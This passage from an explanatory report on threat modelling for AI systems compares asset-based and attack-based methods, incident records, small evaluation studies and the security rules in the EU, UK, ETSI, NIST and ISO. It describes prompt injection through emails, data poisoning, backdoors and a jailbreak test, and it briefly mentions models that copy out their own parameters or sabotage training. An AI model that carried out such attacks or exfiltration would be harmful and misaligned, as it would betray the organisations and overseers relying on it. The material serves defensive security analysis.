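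The respondents described their own systems, and most worked for companies in Europe or North America. The survey also measures what access attackers could get, not how often they try to attack. A team could use it to decide to address attacks through ordinary queries before attacks that need the model's weights. But a team that has examined its own system already knows what outsiders can reach, so it gains little from the survey's averages.

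### Incident records from 2025 and 2026

The situation has changed since then, but less than the number of new reports suggests. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, still finds few documented attacks on AI systems in operation. It reports that attackers much prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to attacks optimised against a particular model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients to evade a network's intrusion detector. Both papers support these statements by citing earlier work, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

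The newer evidence mostly concerns language models and agents. Pustozerova and colleagues show that the number of agent incidents recorded by an OECD monitor is growing. They also list officially registered vulnerabilities, including EchoLeak, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Reprompt and one in GitHub Copilot. Anthropic's allegations about distillation suggest that people copy models through queries on a very large scale.

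All of this is consistent with the view that attackers choose easy methods. Writing an instruction into an email takes no knowledge of gradients, and collecting answers from a chatbot requires only accounts and patience. Some attacks on models are now as easy as older methods.

It is much harder to say how often they happen, because each record has its own way of selecting cases:

| Record | How a case gets in | What a count can't show |
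|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists, users and researchers submit it | Attacks that the victim never noticed or kept quiet |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | MITRE documents an attack, an exercise or a demonstration | How often criminals do the same thing |
| Registered vulnerabilities | Somebody finds and reports a flaw in a product | Whether anybody exploited it |
| OECD monitor | It tracks both incidents and hazards | How many systems were in use and escaped harm |

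The description of the first source comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which adds that the database covers discrimination and misinformation as well as security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics staged some of the second source's "real-world" attacks without malice, and that it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study that found 89 real attack scenarios in the two sources, and warns that many attacks go unreported. Better records may take a while, because *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found no practical standard for reporting AI security incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues still find none for agents.

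CORTEX, a scoring method by Muhammad and colleagues, nevertheless turns incident counts into likelihoods. It sorts the AI Incident Database's cases into 29 groups and gives the quarter of groups with the most incidents the top likelihood score of 5. That quarter includes prompt injection, with 42 incidents, and poisoned training data, with 31. Model copying has only 12, presumably because a provider may not notice it, while a user who receives an offensive answer can post a screenshot.

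The counts also add up to only 624, although the paper describes sorting more than 1,200 incidents into these groups. They include 17 "adversarial input attacks" from the same database in which Apruzzese and colleagues found no attacks of the kind they were looking for. The database has grown since, and the group may include crude disguises that need no gradients, so a team that wants to use the number has to read the 17 cases.

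A recorded case is good evidence that an attack is practical, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the attack is impractical, especially if it would leave the victim's system working normally.

### Microsoft's rule

Microsoft recommends prioritising threats by impact and using likelihood to decide what kind of response to prepare. A severe threat therefore gets attention even if it is rare. The team can rely on people to review and escalate cases of a rare threat, but it needs automated controls for a frequent one.

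Microsoft's argument is about scale. It says that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service, so multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood gives false comfort. Suppose a chatbot handles two billion interactions a day:

2,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,000 failures a day

The firm's email assistant might answer 2,000 questions a day. The same failure would then happen about once every 500 days, and the chance of seeing at least one in a year is

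1 − (1 − 0.000001)^730,000 ≈ 52%

The chatbot's operator needs an automatic check. The firm might reasonably ask its staff to report the failure if they see it.

The example is not a strong objection to multiplication, because multiplying the number of failures by the loss from each gives a sensible answer in both cases. The mistake is to rate "one in a million" as unlikely before working out how many failures that rate produces. If each failure costs CHF 5,000, the chatbot's operator loses CHF 10 million a day and the firm loses about CHF 3,650 a year.

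The case for the rule is stronger when the harm is too large to absorb. A 1% yearly chance of losing CHF 50 million averages CHF 500,000 a year, the same as a certain yearly loss of that amount. But a firm might survive the certain loss and go bankrupt from the unlikely one, and the average doesn't show this difference.

The rule also helps against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can reuse any text that works. A rate of one in a million measures how often users trigger the failure by accident, so the team can infer little from it about how often someone searching for the failure would find it.

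### Why impact alone can't finish the ranking

Ranking by impact puts too many threats at the top. The firm's contracts could leak through a stolen password, an instruction hidden in an email, a backdoor planted before fine-tuning or broken encryption on the connection to the supplier. The impact is the same in every case because the same contracts leak. Impact depends mainly on the asset, and any valuable asset can be attacked in many ways.

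The firm still has to decide where to spend its money. Suppose two of these attacks would each cost it CHF 1 million, but one has a 20% chance of succeeding in a given year and the other 2%. For each, a control that costs CHF 15,000 a year would halve the chance. The control would prevent an average loss of CHF 100,000 a year from the likelier attack but only CHF 10,000 from the other, which is less than the control costs. Ranking the attacks by impact alone would miss this difference and give them equal priority.

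Microsoft could answer that the rarer threat should simply get a cheaper response, such as human review. This works for a few threats but not for a long list, because reviewers also have to deal with false alarms. With 12 rare but severe threats, ten false alarms a day for each and 15 minutes per alarm, the firm would need

12 × 10 × 15 = 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours of review a day

Apruzzese and colleagues take the opposite view from Microsoft. They argue that real defenders will put the most likely threats first, and that developers won't build defences against unlikely attacks. That is a fair description of how companies spend money, but ranking threats this way requires likelihoods that can't be estimated from the incident records.

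The effort an attack takes is easier to estimate than the frequency of attacks, because it depends on the firm's own system. An outsider can easily email the assistant an instruction, whereas planting a backdoor means getting suitable messages into the mailbox before the next round of fine-tuning and waiting for the new model. The firm can therefore use its asset list to rank contracts above less important data, and then use an attack tree to put the easiest routes to the contracts first. Where it has to guess, it can multiply the guess by ten, and it doesn't need a better estimate if the email attack still comes before the backdoor.

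## What have tests of these methods shown?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether people find more flaws in a machine-learning system by starting from assets or from attacks. The closest evidence is one small user test, one comparison on a company's software, several worked examples, and older experiments on ordinary software.

There is little research on threat modelling methods that cover AI. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* reports a June 2025 literature search that found 337 candidate papers, of which eight met its criteria. The paper classes the evaluations in those eight as six case studies, one proof of concept and one usability study.

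### The ThreatFinderAI experiment

Von der Assen and colleagues tested their asset-centric tool on a healthcare platform that was still in development. The platform would collect and share clinical data and train models on it. Four experts first analysed the design without the tool. Two knew conventional security, one knew AI security and one was a data scientist. They drew the system and its trust boundaries, considered who might attack it, and gathered possible threats by hand from industry reports and academic papers. They identified 44 threats.

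Seven other people then watched a video tutorial, received a description of the platform and analysed it with ThreatFinderAI. None of them reported any knowledge of security. The experts compared the results with their own list and judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat.

The participants also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100.

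| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Found every relevant threat | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 55 |
| Data science | Practical | Yes | 70 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | Yes | 85 |
| Software systems | Theoretical | No | 52.5 |
| Information systems | Little or none | No | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes | 75 |
| Law | Little or none | No | 45 |

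The mean score is

(55 + 70 + 85 + 52.5 + 52.5 + 75 + 45) / 7 = 435 / 7 ≈ 62

The paper calls this acceptable, but only three of the seven scores are above 68, the usual benchmark for an average product. The four people who found everything gave the tool 71 on average, and the other three gave it 50. Perhaps the tool works well for people who get used to it quickly, but seven people are too few to tell.

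Seven people are also too few to estimate the success rate well. Four of the seven succeeded (57%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 90%. The paper suggests that knowledge of AI helped. Both data scientists succeeded, but so did the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify the assets, and two people with the same degree and the same theoretical knowledge of AI got different results. The paper's summary says that participants identified all potential threats, but only four of the seven did.

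### Did the participants choose well?

ThreatFinderAI's graph contained 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list. The other 52, or 54%, were not on that list. A participant who accepted every suggestion would therefore have found everything the experts found, without having to judge any of it. Two standard measures show the difference:

recall = expert threats found / all expert threats = 44 / 44 = 100%

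precision = expert threats found / all threats reported = 44 / 96 ≈ 46%

The experiment measured something close to recall, the share of relevant threats that participants identified. Von der Assen and colleagues mention that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but don't say how many irrelevant ones each participant kept. A team that takes 96 threats to its engineers when only 44 are relevant could waste a lot of the engineers' time.

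Some of the 52 extra threats may be real ones that the experts missed. According to the paper, nobody can prove the experts' list complete. Somebody would have to check each extra threat against the platform to find out.

The experiment also can't show whether starting from assets helped. No group used an attack-based method, and no group of beginners worked without the tool. Since the tool takes its threats from attack catalogues, the catalogues may account for most of any benefit. A simple check would have been to give another seven beginners the same 96 threats as a plain list. The paper doesn't report how long anyone took, so it isn't clear whether the tool saved time.

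In a separate demonstration in *ThreatFinderAI*, Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues apply the tool to a fictitious company's customer-service chatbot. The demonstration illustrates the steps but includes no measurements.

### Worked examples

The Intel paper by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contains two case studies, the company assistant and the programming agent, but no measurements. It bases its argument about reuse on the structure of the method, although the authors could have tested that argument by timing two teams. Von der Assen and colleagues point out that the evidence for STRIDE-AI is a single use case without any users.

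*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2025 case study by Jaal and Bahsi, applied ordinary STRIDE to a system that monitors patients at home and trains its own models. In this system-based analysis, Jaal and Bahsi drew a diagram that included data preparation, training, tuning and performance monitoring, then went through the machine-learning parts one by one. They found 18 threats. Eight were attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning, and ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping on patient data.

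Jaal and Bahsi validated the result by surveying four experts from their own professional networks. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, which is some evidence against false alarms. But three of them said that other threats were missing or needed more attention, including insiders, human error, physical attacks, privilege escalation and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these threats aren't specific to machine learning, though they accepted that some deserved another look. This reply is hard to reconcile with their aim of covering machine-learning threats and conventional ones together. The survey also shows that reviewers' approval is weak evidence of completeness, because it is easier to agree that a listed threat is relevant than to think of one that nobody listed.

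A master's thesis from the University of Tartu has a more impressive-looking number. Karagjaur (2025), in *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, took 24 kinds of threat from 45 publications and linked them to the assets of a language-model system. The list of threats is attack-based, and its arrangement is asset-based. Karagjaur then compared the seven system assets with the components of a real model, Mistral Small 3.1, and calculated a completeness score of 0.93. Six of the seven assets were fully represented in the real system, so the score is consistent with giving the remaining one half a point:

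(6 + 0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.93

The score therefore measures how well the asset list describes one model. It doesn't mean that the method finds 93% of the threats.

Karagjaur also ran 100 jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training. Of the prompts that applied, 78% produced harmful output without the official safety measure and 70% with it. This confirms that one listed threat is real and that the protection was weak. An analyst could have run the same test after reading about jailbreaks in any catalogue, so it does little to show whether starting from assets helps.

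### A comparison on a company's own system

*Emerging Challenges* compared three of the methods from its search on the same system, which makes it the closest to a direct test. The system was software that a small German company had built to read customers' emails and attachments and produce market reports for them. It had ten processes, three of which used a language model, along with seven data stores and 27 data flows.

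The researchers applied each method themselves. One was ThreatFinderAI, and the other two were:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework is mainly asset-based. It groups assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
- ADMIn is attack-based. It lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs.

One study scored three methods by how well their results covered the relevant entries in OWASP's top ten risks for language-model applications. All three identified some risks specific to generative AI, but in very different levels of detail. The study found limited support for some categories, particularly problems involving the software supply chain or people, so a company that used only one of these methods could easily overlook a compromised component or staff who trust the output too much.

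The scoring can't show which approach finds more flaws. A method can cover the category "prompt injection" without identifying the email attachment an attacker could use. The OWASP list is also a catalogue of known risks, so a method earns no credit for an unusual threat that an analyst finds by asking who can read a particular file. The researchers considered only the parts of the system that work with the language model and the data that flows in and out of those parts, so the test would have excluded an exposed log elsewhere in the system, like the one that held the email assistant's prompts.

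Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated each method on criteria such as its usefulness, the clarity of its suggested defences and the effort it would take. They were well placed to judge whether a threat made sense for their software, but they hadn't carried out any of the analyses, so their ratings of effort are predictions.

### Tests of automated tools

Automated tools make large tests easier because they remove the need to recruit dozens of analysts. Leo and colleagues evaluated Amazon's ThreatForest on seven applications, including one generative AI application. A single call to a language model produced individual threats of equal or better quality than ThreatForest's. This comparison was fairer than most because both approaches used the same model and analysed the same kind of material.

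But a panel of language models did most of the scoring. Their scores agreed closely, but that doesn't show that they were right. The panel also scored only what the tool had produced. Without a list of known flaws in the applications, nobody could calculate how many the tool had missed.

Grofsky (2025) describes AegisShield, a tool that combines STRIDE and MITRE ATT&CK with a language model. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats from the tool with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies. The tool's threats were easier to read than the experts' and, by a statistical measure of similarity, close to them in meaning. The tool also matched 85.4% of its threats to an ATT&CK technique.

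None of these measures shows whether a threat applies to the system. For example, "An attacker could steal customer data" would be easy to read and would resemble something in almost any expert's list. The 85.4% isn't comparable with ThreatForest's 29%, because the ThreatForest panel judged whether each match was defensible.

### Experiments on ordinary software

Researchers have done better experiments on conventional systems. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the largest of these. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes how more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals, worked in teams on an aircraft-maintenance application and a drone. Each team learnt one method and applied it to one system, then learnt a second method and applied it to the other.

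The researchers compared STRIDE with two less familiar methods. Security Cards is a deck of 42 cards that prompts a team to consider harm to people and attackers' motives, resources and techniques. In Persona non Grata, the team invents specific attackers, such as a contractor with a grudge, and works out what they would do. The table combines Mead's results with those in Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues' *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (2018), from the same institute.

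| Method | Starting point | Teams | Threats found | False alarms | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | System diagram | 13 | Varied greatly by team | Few | Low |
| Security Cards | Prompts about harm and attackers | 23 | Almost all types, across all teams | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | Imagined attackers | 17 | A limited range of types | Few | Highest |

Teams did not typically report a majority of the valid threats with any of the three methods. With Security Cards, the 23 teams together reported almost every type of threat, but a company has only one team, which would probably miss many of them.

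The researchers used threats identified by professionals as their reference list. Mead warns that threats outside the list may be false alarms or just unusual. The same difficulty applies to ThreatFinderAI's 52 extra threats.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, also found that people using STRIDE tend to miss threats. The researchers had 57 master's students in computer science apply it and measured how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many of their threats were wrong and how many they overlooked. Shevchenko and colleagues summarise the result as a moderately low rate of false alarms and a moderately high rate of missed threats. A short STRIDE report with no obvious mistakes could therefore still omit many threats.

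### Attack trees against misuse cases

None of those methods is attack-based in the sense used here. The best controlled evidence on attack trees comes from Opdahl and Sindre (2009), who compared them with misuse cases in two experiments with 28 and 35 participants. A misuse case describes something the system should not let anyone do, and analysts usually draw it next to the system's normal uses. The experiments therefore compared starting from an attacker's goal, as attack trees do, with starting from what the system does.

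Each participant worked alone on two tasks, using attack trees for one and misuse cases for the other, and the order varied between participants. They found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of the system's normal uses. Their opinions of the two techniques were similar, and a person's opinion of a technique didn't predict how well they did with it. This is a good reason not to rely on usability scores and developer surveys when choosing a method.

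Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at work. The practitioners also found more threats with attack trees, so the advantage isn't limited to students.

These experiments mainly counted threats. Someone who lists ten ways to steal a password scores higher than someone who finds the one unprotected database, so the counts don't show which method leaves a system safer.

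### What carries over to machine learning?

The differences between teams probably carry over to machine-learning systems. If teams with the same method and documents disagree about an aircraft-maintenance application, they are unlikely to agree more about a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down. One team's analysis is then weak evidence that a machine-learning system has no serious flaws beyond those already found, whatever method the team used.

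The advantage of attack trees is less certain. Most people who work with software can think of ways to steal a password, but fewer know how to plant a backdoor in training data. Shevchenko and colleagues warn that attack trees require considerable security expertise and give little guidance on how to find attacks. A catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS might make up for this, and the ThreatFinderAI result suggests that beginners can do a lot with one. Nobody has tested attack trees with and without a catalogue on a machine-learning system.

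None of these studies tested asset-based analysis, so they give it even less support. The closest is a 2018 study of Center of Gravity, a military planning technique that starts from risk. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), the 25 practitioners in that study produced very accurate results. But they used only that technique, so the study can't show whether they would have done better with another.

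In *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, Mead (2021) listed testing several methods on machine-learning systems as a possible project. Her institute had already combined Security Cards and Persona non Grata into a hybrid method and tried it on a medium-sized project. The project's managers wanted changes to the method, and the researchers couldn't draw general conclusions from the result.

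### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would need a system with flaws that the organisers know about and the participants don't. The organisers could build a working copy of the firm's email assistant with 20 flaws, and confirm each one by exploiting it or causing the harm it allows. Nobody could then dispute whether a flaw was real, as they can when the flaws come from an expert's list.

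The choice of flaws could easily determine which approach does better. If all 20 came from ATLAS, the attack-based teams would already have a list containing every one. A fairer set might include five attacks from ATLAS, five attacks published after the version of ATLAS in use, five ordinary faults such as readable prompt logs, and five ways the assistant could cause harm without an attacker. Someone with no stake in either approach should choose the flaws.

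The organisers would assign teams at random to an asset-based method, an attack-based method or no set method. Every team would get the same documents, the same list of attacks and the same amount of training. The teams with no set method are needed because both approaches might work no better than a few hours of careful thought.

A team would get credit for a flaw only if its report said where the flaw was and what could go wrong, so "prompt injection is a risk" wouldn't count. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would calculate its recall, the share of the 20 hidden flaws it found. They would also check every other threat the team reported, so that a real flaw the organisers hadn't noticed wouldn't count as a false alarm.

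The number of teams depends on how much they vary. Suppose the number of flaws found has a standard deviation of σ = 4 between teams, and a difference of δ = 3 flaws would be large enough to matter. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 9 ≈ 28 teams

Three groups of 28 three-person teams each would total 252 people, about the size of the Software Engineering Institute's study. With seven teams in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about six flaws or more.

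Each team should record when it finds each threat, because the approach that finds more threats in the first two hours might not be the one that finds more after two days. This difference would matter to a firm that has only an afternoon for the work. The teams should also record the time they spend breaking attacks into requirements, since the asset-based method depends on that step.

A single round would be unfair to the asset-based method, because its main promised benefit is less work in later analyses. The organisers should therefore bring the teams back a month later, publish ten new attacks and change the assistant so it trains on the firm's email. They could then measure how long each team takes to update its analysis and how many new flaws it finds. This would be the first real test of the Intel paper's argument about reuse.

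The same results could show whether a second analysis should use the other approach, as NIST recommends. Suppose 70% of asset-based teams find the exposed logs but only 10% of attack-based teams do, and the figures are reversed for a backdoor. If teams work independently, the chance that at least one of two teams finds each flaw is:

| Pair of teams | Exposed logs | Backdoor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
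| Two asset-based | 1 − 0.3² = 91% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 55% |
| Two attack-based | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 1 − 0.3² = 91% | 55% |
| One of each | 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 73% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 73% | 73% |

These numbers are invented, and the mixed pair does better only because the two approaches miss different flaws. If both kinds of team tend to miss the same flaws, a second analysis using the other approach would add no more than repeating the first with new people.

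## What do laws and standards ask for?

Regulators and standards bodies haven't settled on one approach. Some requirements start from assets, such as a duty to keep an inventory or protect a particular asset, while others start from attacks, such as a duty to withstand data poisoning. Many official texts contain both kinds, often without explaining how a team should connect them.

### The EU AI Act

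Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Part of its fifth paragraph starts from what needs protection, requiring these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their "use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

The same paragraph also requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. It doesn't list prompt injection. A lawyer could argue that prompt injection falls under "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but that phrase fits an image that a model misreads better than a stranger's email containing instructions that an assistant follows.

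The word "unauthorised" raises the same problem as Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity, because an advertiser who plants a backdoor has permission to upload images.

The fourth paragraph of Article 15 applies even without an attacker. It requires resilience to errors and faults, and requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. They also find shortcomings in the provisions and a mismatch between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

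Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. Point (d) of its first paragraph requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for two assets, the model and its physical infrastructure, but names no attacks. Point (a), however, requires adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amending regulation of July 2026. The dates are now:

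| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15 | High-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. High-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply to them have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that releases a recruitment tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes afterwards might therefore never have to meet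 Article 15.

The amendment moved the dates but did not change the list of attacks. The list is from June 2024, so it will be almost three and a half years old when it first applies. MITRE ATLAS, by comparison, grew by about half in the eight months to May 2026.

### What the EU's code of practice adds

Article 55 doesn't define "adequate". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives providers a way to meet the requirement. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the code. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

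The code's security rules start with attackers. Each company sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's five security levels would suit this purpose, and the code mentions the RAND report as relevant guidance.

Most of the detailed measures concern one asset, the parameters of models that the company hasn't released. The company must keep a registry of every device and location that stores them, encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and limit who can enter the data centres. Each measure has an objective, and the company can substitute another measure that achieves it. The measures don't mention design know-how, the asset that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found hard to protect.

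A few measures are attack-based. Companies check training data for signs of tampering and carry out frequent red-teaming. The section on insiders covers employees and also models that copy out their own parameters or sabotage training, and it calls for isolated environments to contain these models.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect the public, because a thief would gain little that wasn't already available. But the company could still lose a valuable product, so its own asset list should be longer than the one the code implies.

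### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) includes both approaches as separate principles. It is voluntary and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

Principle 5 is asset-based. Developers, operators and those who control the data "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets depend on each other. They must also track and authenticate these assets and manage their versions.

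Principle 3 is mainly attack-based. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats", and their threat modelling "should" address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). The code therefore requires the inventory and threat analysis but only recommends covering these attacks. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk of AI, but it is not among the examples in Principle 3.

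The code connects assets and attacks mostly where it covers recovery from an incident. Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to specific attacks on AI, and should be able to restore a known good state. To do that after a poisoning attack, they need to know which versions of the data and model predate it. The code doesn't tell a team to start its threat modelling from the asset inventory.

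The clearest connection is in Principle 8, on documentation. Developers who train on public data should record at least where and when they obtained each item, such as a web page's URL and the download time. If a website announces that somebody altered its pages between 3 and 9 May, a developer with these records can check whether it copied the site that week. Without them, it may have to search the whole dataset for text it can't fully describe.

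The same idea would help the firm that fine-tunes its assistant on old email. If the firm records the sender and date of every message in the training set, it can later find a malicious sender's messages and retrain without them.

The UK government wrote the code partly as a basis for an international standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI first released a technical specification, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable ones. ETSI published the full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

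ETSI kept threat evaluation and asset tracking as separate principles, with threats under design and assets under development. A team that followed the document in order would evaluate threats before reaching the principle on assets. ETSI has also written a companion document on how to check whether a system conforms.

### NIST's profile and overlays

In the United States, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, with a fuller draft due in 2026. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

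The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve. Under "asset management", the organisation keeps inventories of its hardware, software, services and data. Under "risk assessment", it identifies and records threats, then sets priorities based on those threats and on vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts. Both are part of the "Identify" function, so the profile takes both approaches from the framework without ranking them.

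NIST is also developing control overlays for AI. An overlay takes NIST's large catalogue of security controls and selects and adapts those that suit a particular situation. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed five situations:

- using a generative model, for instance as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning a predictive model
- running a single AI agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems

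A team with an advertisement filter would start from the predictive overlay, and the firm with the email assistant would start from the generative or single-agent one. This saves work because NIST has already done some of the analysis. But an overlay doesn't include the fact that this particular firm lets strangers' emails into its prompts, so the firm still needs its own threat model.

### From asset to risk in a car

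ISO/IEC 27005 lets an organisation identify risks from events or from assets, but the standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, links assets and attacks in one chain. Suppose a car has a camera and a model that reads speed-limit signs, and its cruise control adjusts the speed to match. The analysis might go like this:

1. **Asset:** The team chooses the speed limit that the model reports. The property to protect is its integrity.
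2. **Damage scenario:** The car reads a 30 km/h sign as 80, speeds up in a village and hits a pedestrian. The team rates the impact on road users for safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. Here the safety impact is "severe", the highest rating.
3. **Threat scenario:** Somebody causes the model to report the wrong limit. The team can use STRIDE to find such scenarios.
4. **Attack paths:** An attacker could put a printed pattern on the sign, or break into the supplier's systems and send cars an altered model as an update.
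5. **Attack feasibility:** The team rates how hard each path is.
6. **Risk value:** The team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5, then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The first two steps are asset-based, and the threat scenario leads into the attack-based work on paths and feasibility. The standard doesn't supply a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, so the team has to rely on its own knowledge in the fourth step. If nobody on the team knows about backdoors, the analysis may omit a third path that a diagram of the car wouldn't show, through the supplier's training images.

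One of the standard's example methods rates feasibility by adding up points for the effort an attack takes. The scale below comes from the standard, but the ratings for the camera are invented.

| Factor | Pattern on a sign | Altered update |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Confidential: 7 |
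| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 10 | 40 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low feasibility. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 5 with high feasibility and 2 with very low feasibility. The team would therefore deal with the sign first. It could let the car speed up only when its map shows the same limit as the sign, so an attacker would have to alter the map too.

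One objection to this ranking is that the pattern affects cars that pass one sign, while the update could affect every car of that model. Both have the highest impact rating because the required categories describe harm to road users and don't count vehicles. A manufacturer that wants to account for fleet size has to add that factor itself.

The risk value also depends on the rating method. The standard allows a simpler method based on how remotely an attacker can reach the system, in which an attack over a network counts as highly feasible. The altered update would then have a risk value of 5 instead of 2, although the car and the attack are the same. The pattern on the sign is hard to rate this way because the attacker never connects to the car.

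Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to the camera, because the Act leaves cars mostly to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval. Those rules include UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and consider the threats listed in its annex. A manufacturer can organise that work with ISO/SAE 21434, which starts from assets, and then check the resulting analysis against the threats in the annex.

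### Auditing an inventory and testing an attack

A duty framed by assets is easy to audit. For the registry in the EU's code, an auditor could pick 100 entries and check that each copy of the parameters is where the company says it is. But this can't reveal a copy that nobody registered. If the auditor instead searches 100 devices chosen at random, and 2% of all the company's devices hold a forgotten copy, the chance of finding at least one is

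1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A company can also formally meet such a duty and still miss a threat. Its inventory might list the training data, its location and the model that depends on it, but not that any advertiser can add to the data. The UK code calls for a record of assets and their connections, but doesn't explicitly call for a record of who could change each asset.

A duty framed by attacks is easier to test. An auditor can plant 250 poisoned documents in a copy of the training data and count how many the company's checks remove, which tests the checks themselves rather than the company's written policy. Yet Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand or what counts as a pass, so two auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same system. Its paragraph on benchmarks mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

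The list of attacks also goes out of date quickly. Legislators can leave it open, as the UK code does with "such as", but an auditor will then find it harder to fault a team for ignoring an attack that the text doesn't name. If the list is closed, a team can pass every test and still be exposed to newer attacks.

The UK code's advice on data records partly avoids both problems. An auditor can give the developer a web page's address and a date, and ask whether the page's text is in the training set. The developer needs a real inventory to answer. The auditor can ask the same question about any kind of poisoning traced to a page, including kinds nobody had described when the government wrote the code.
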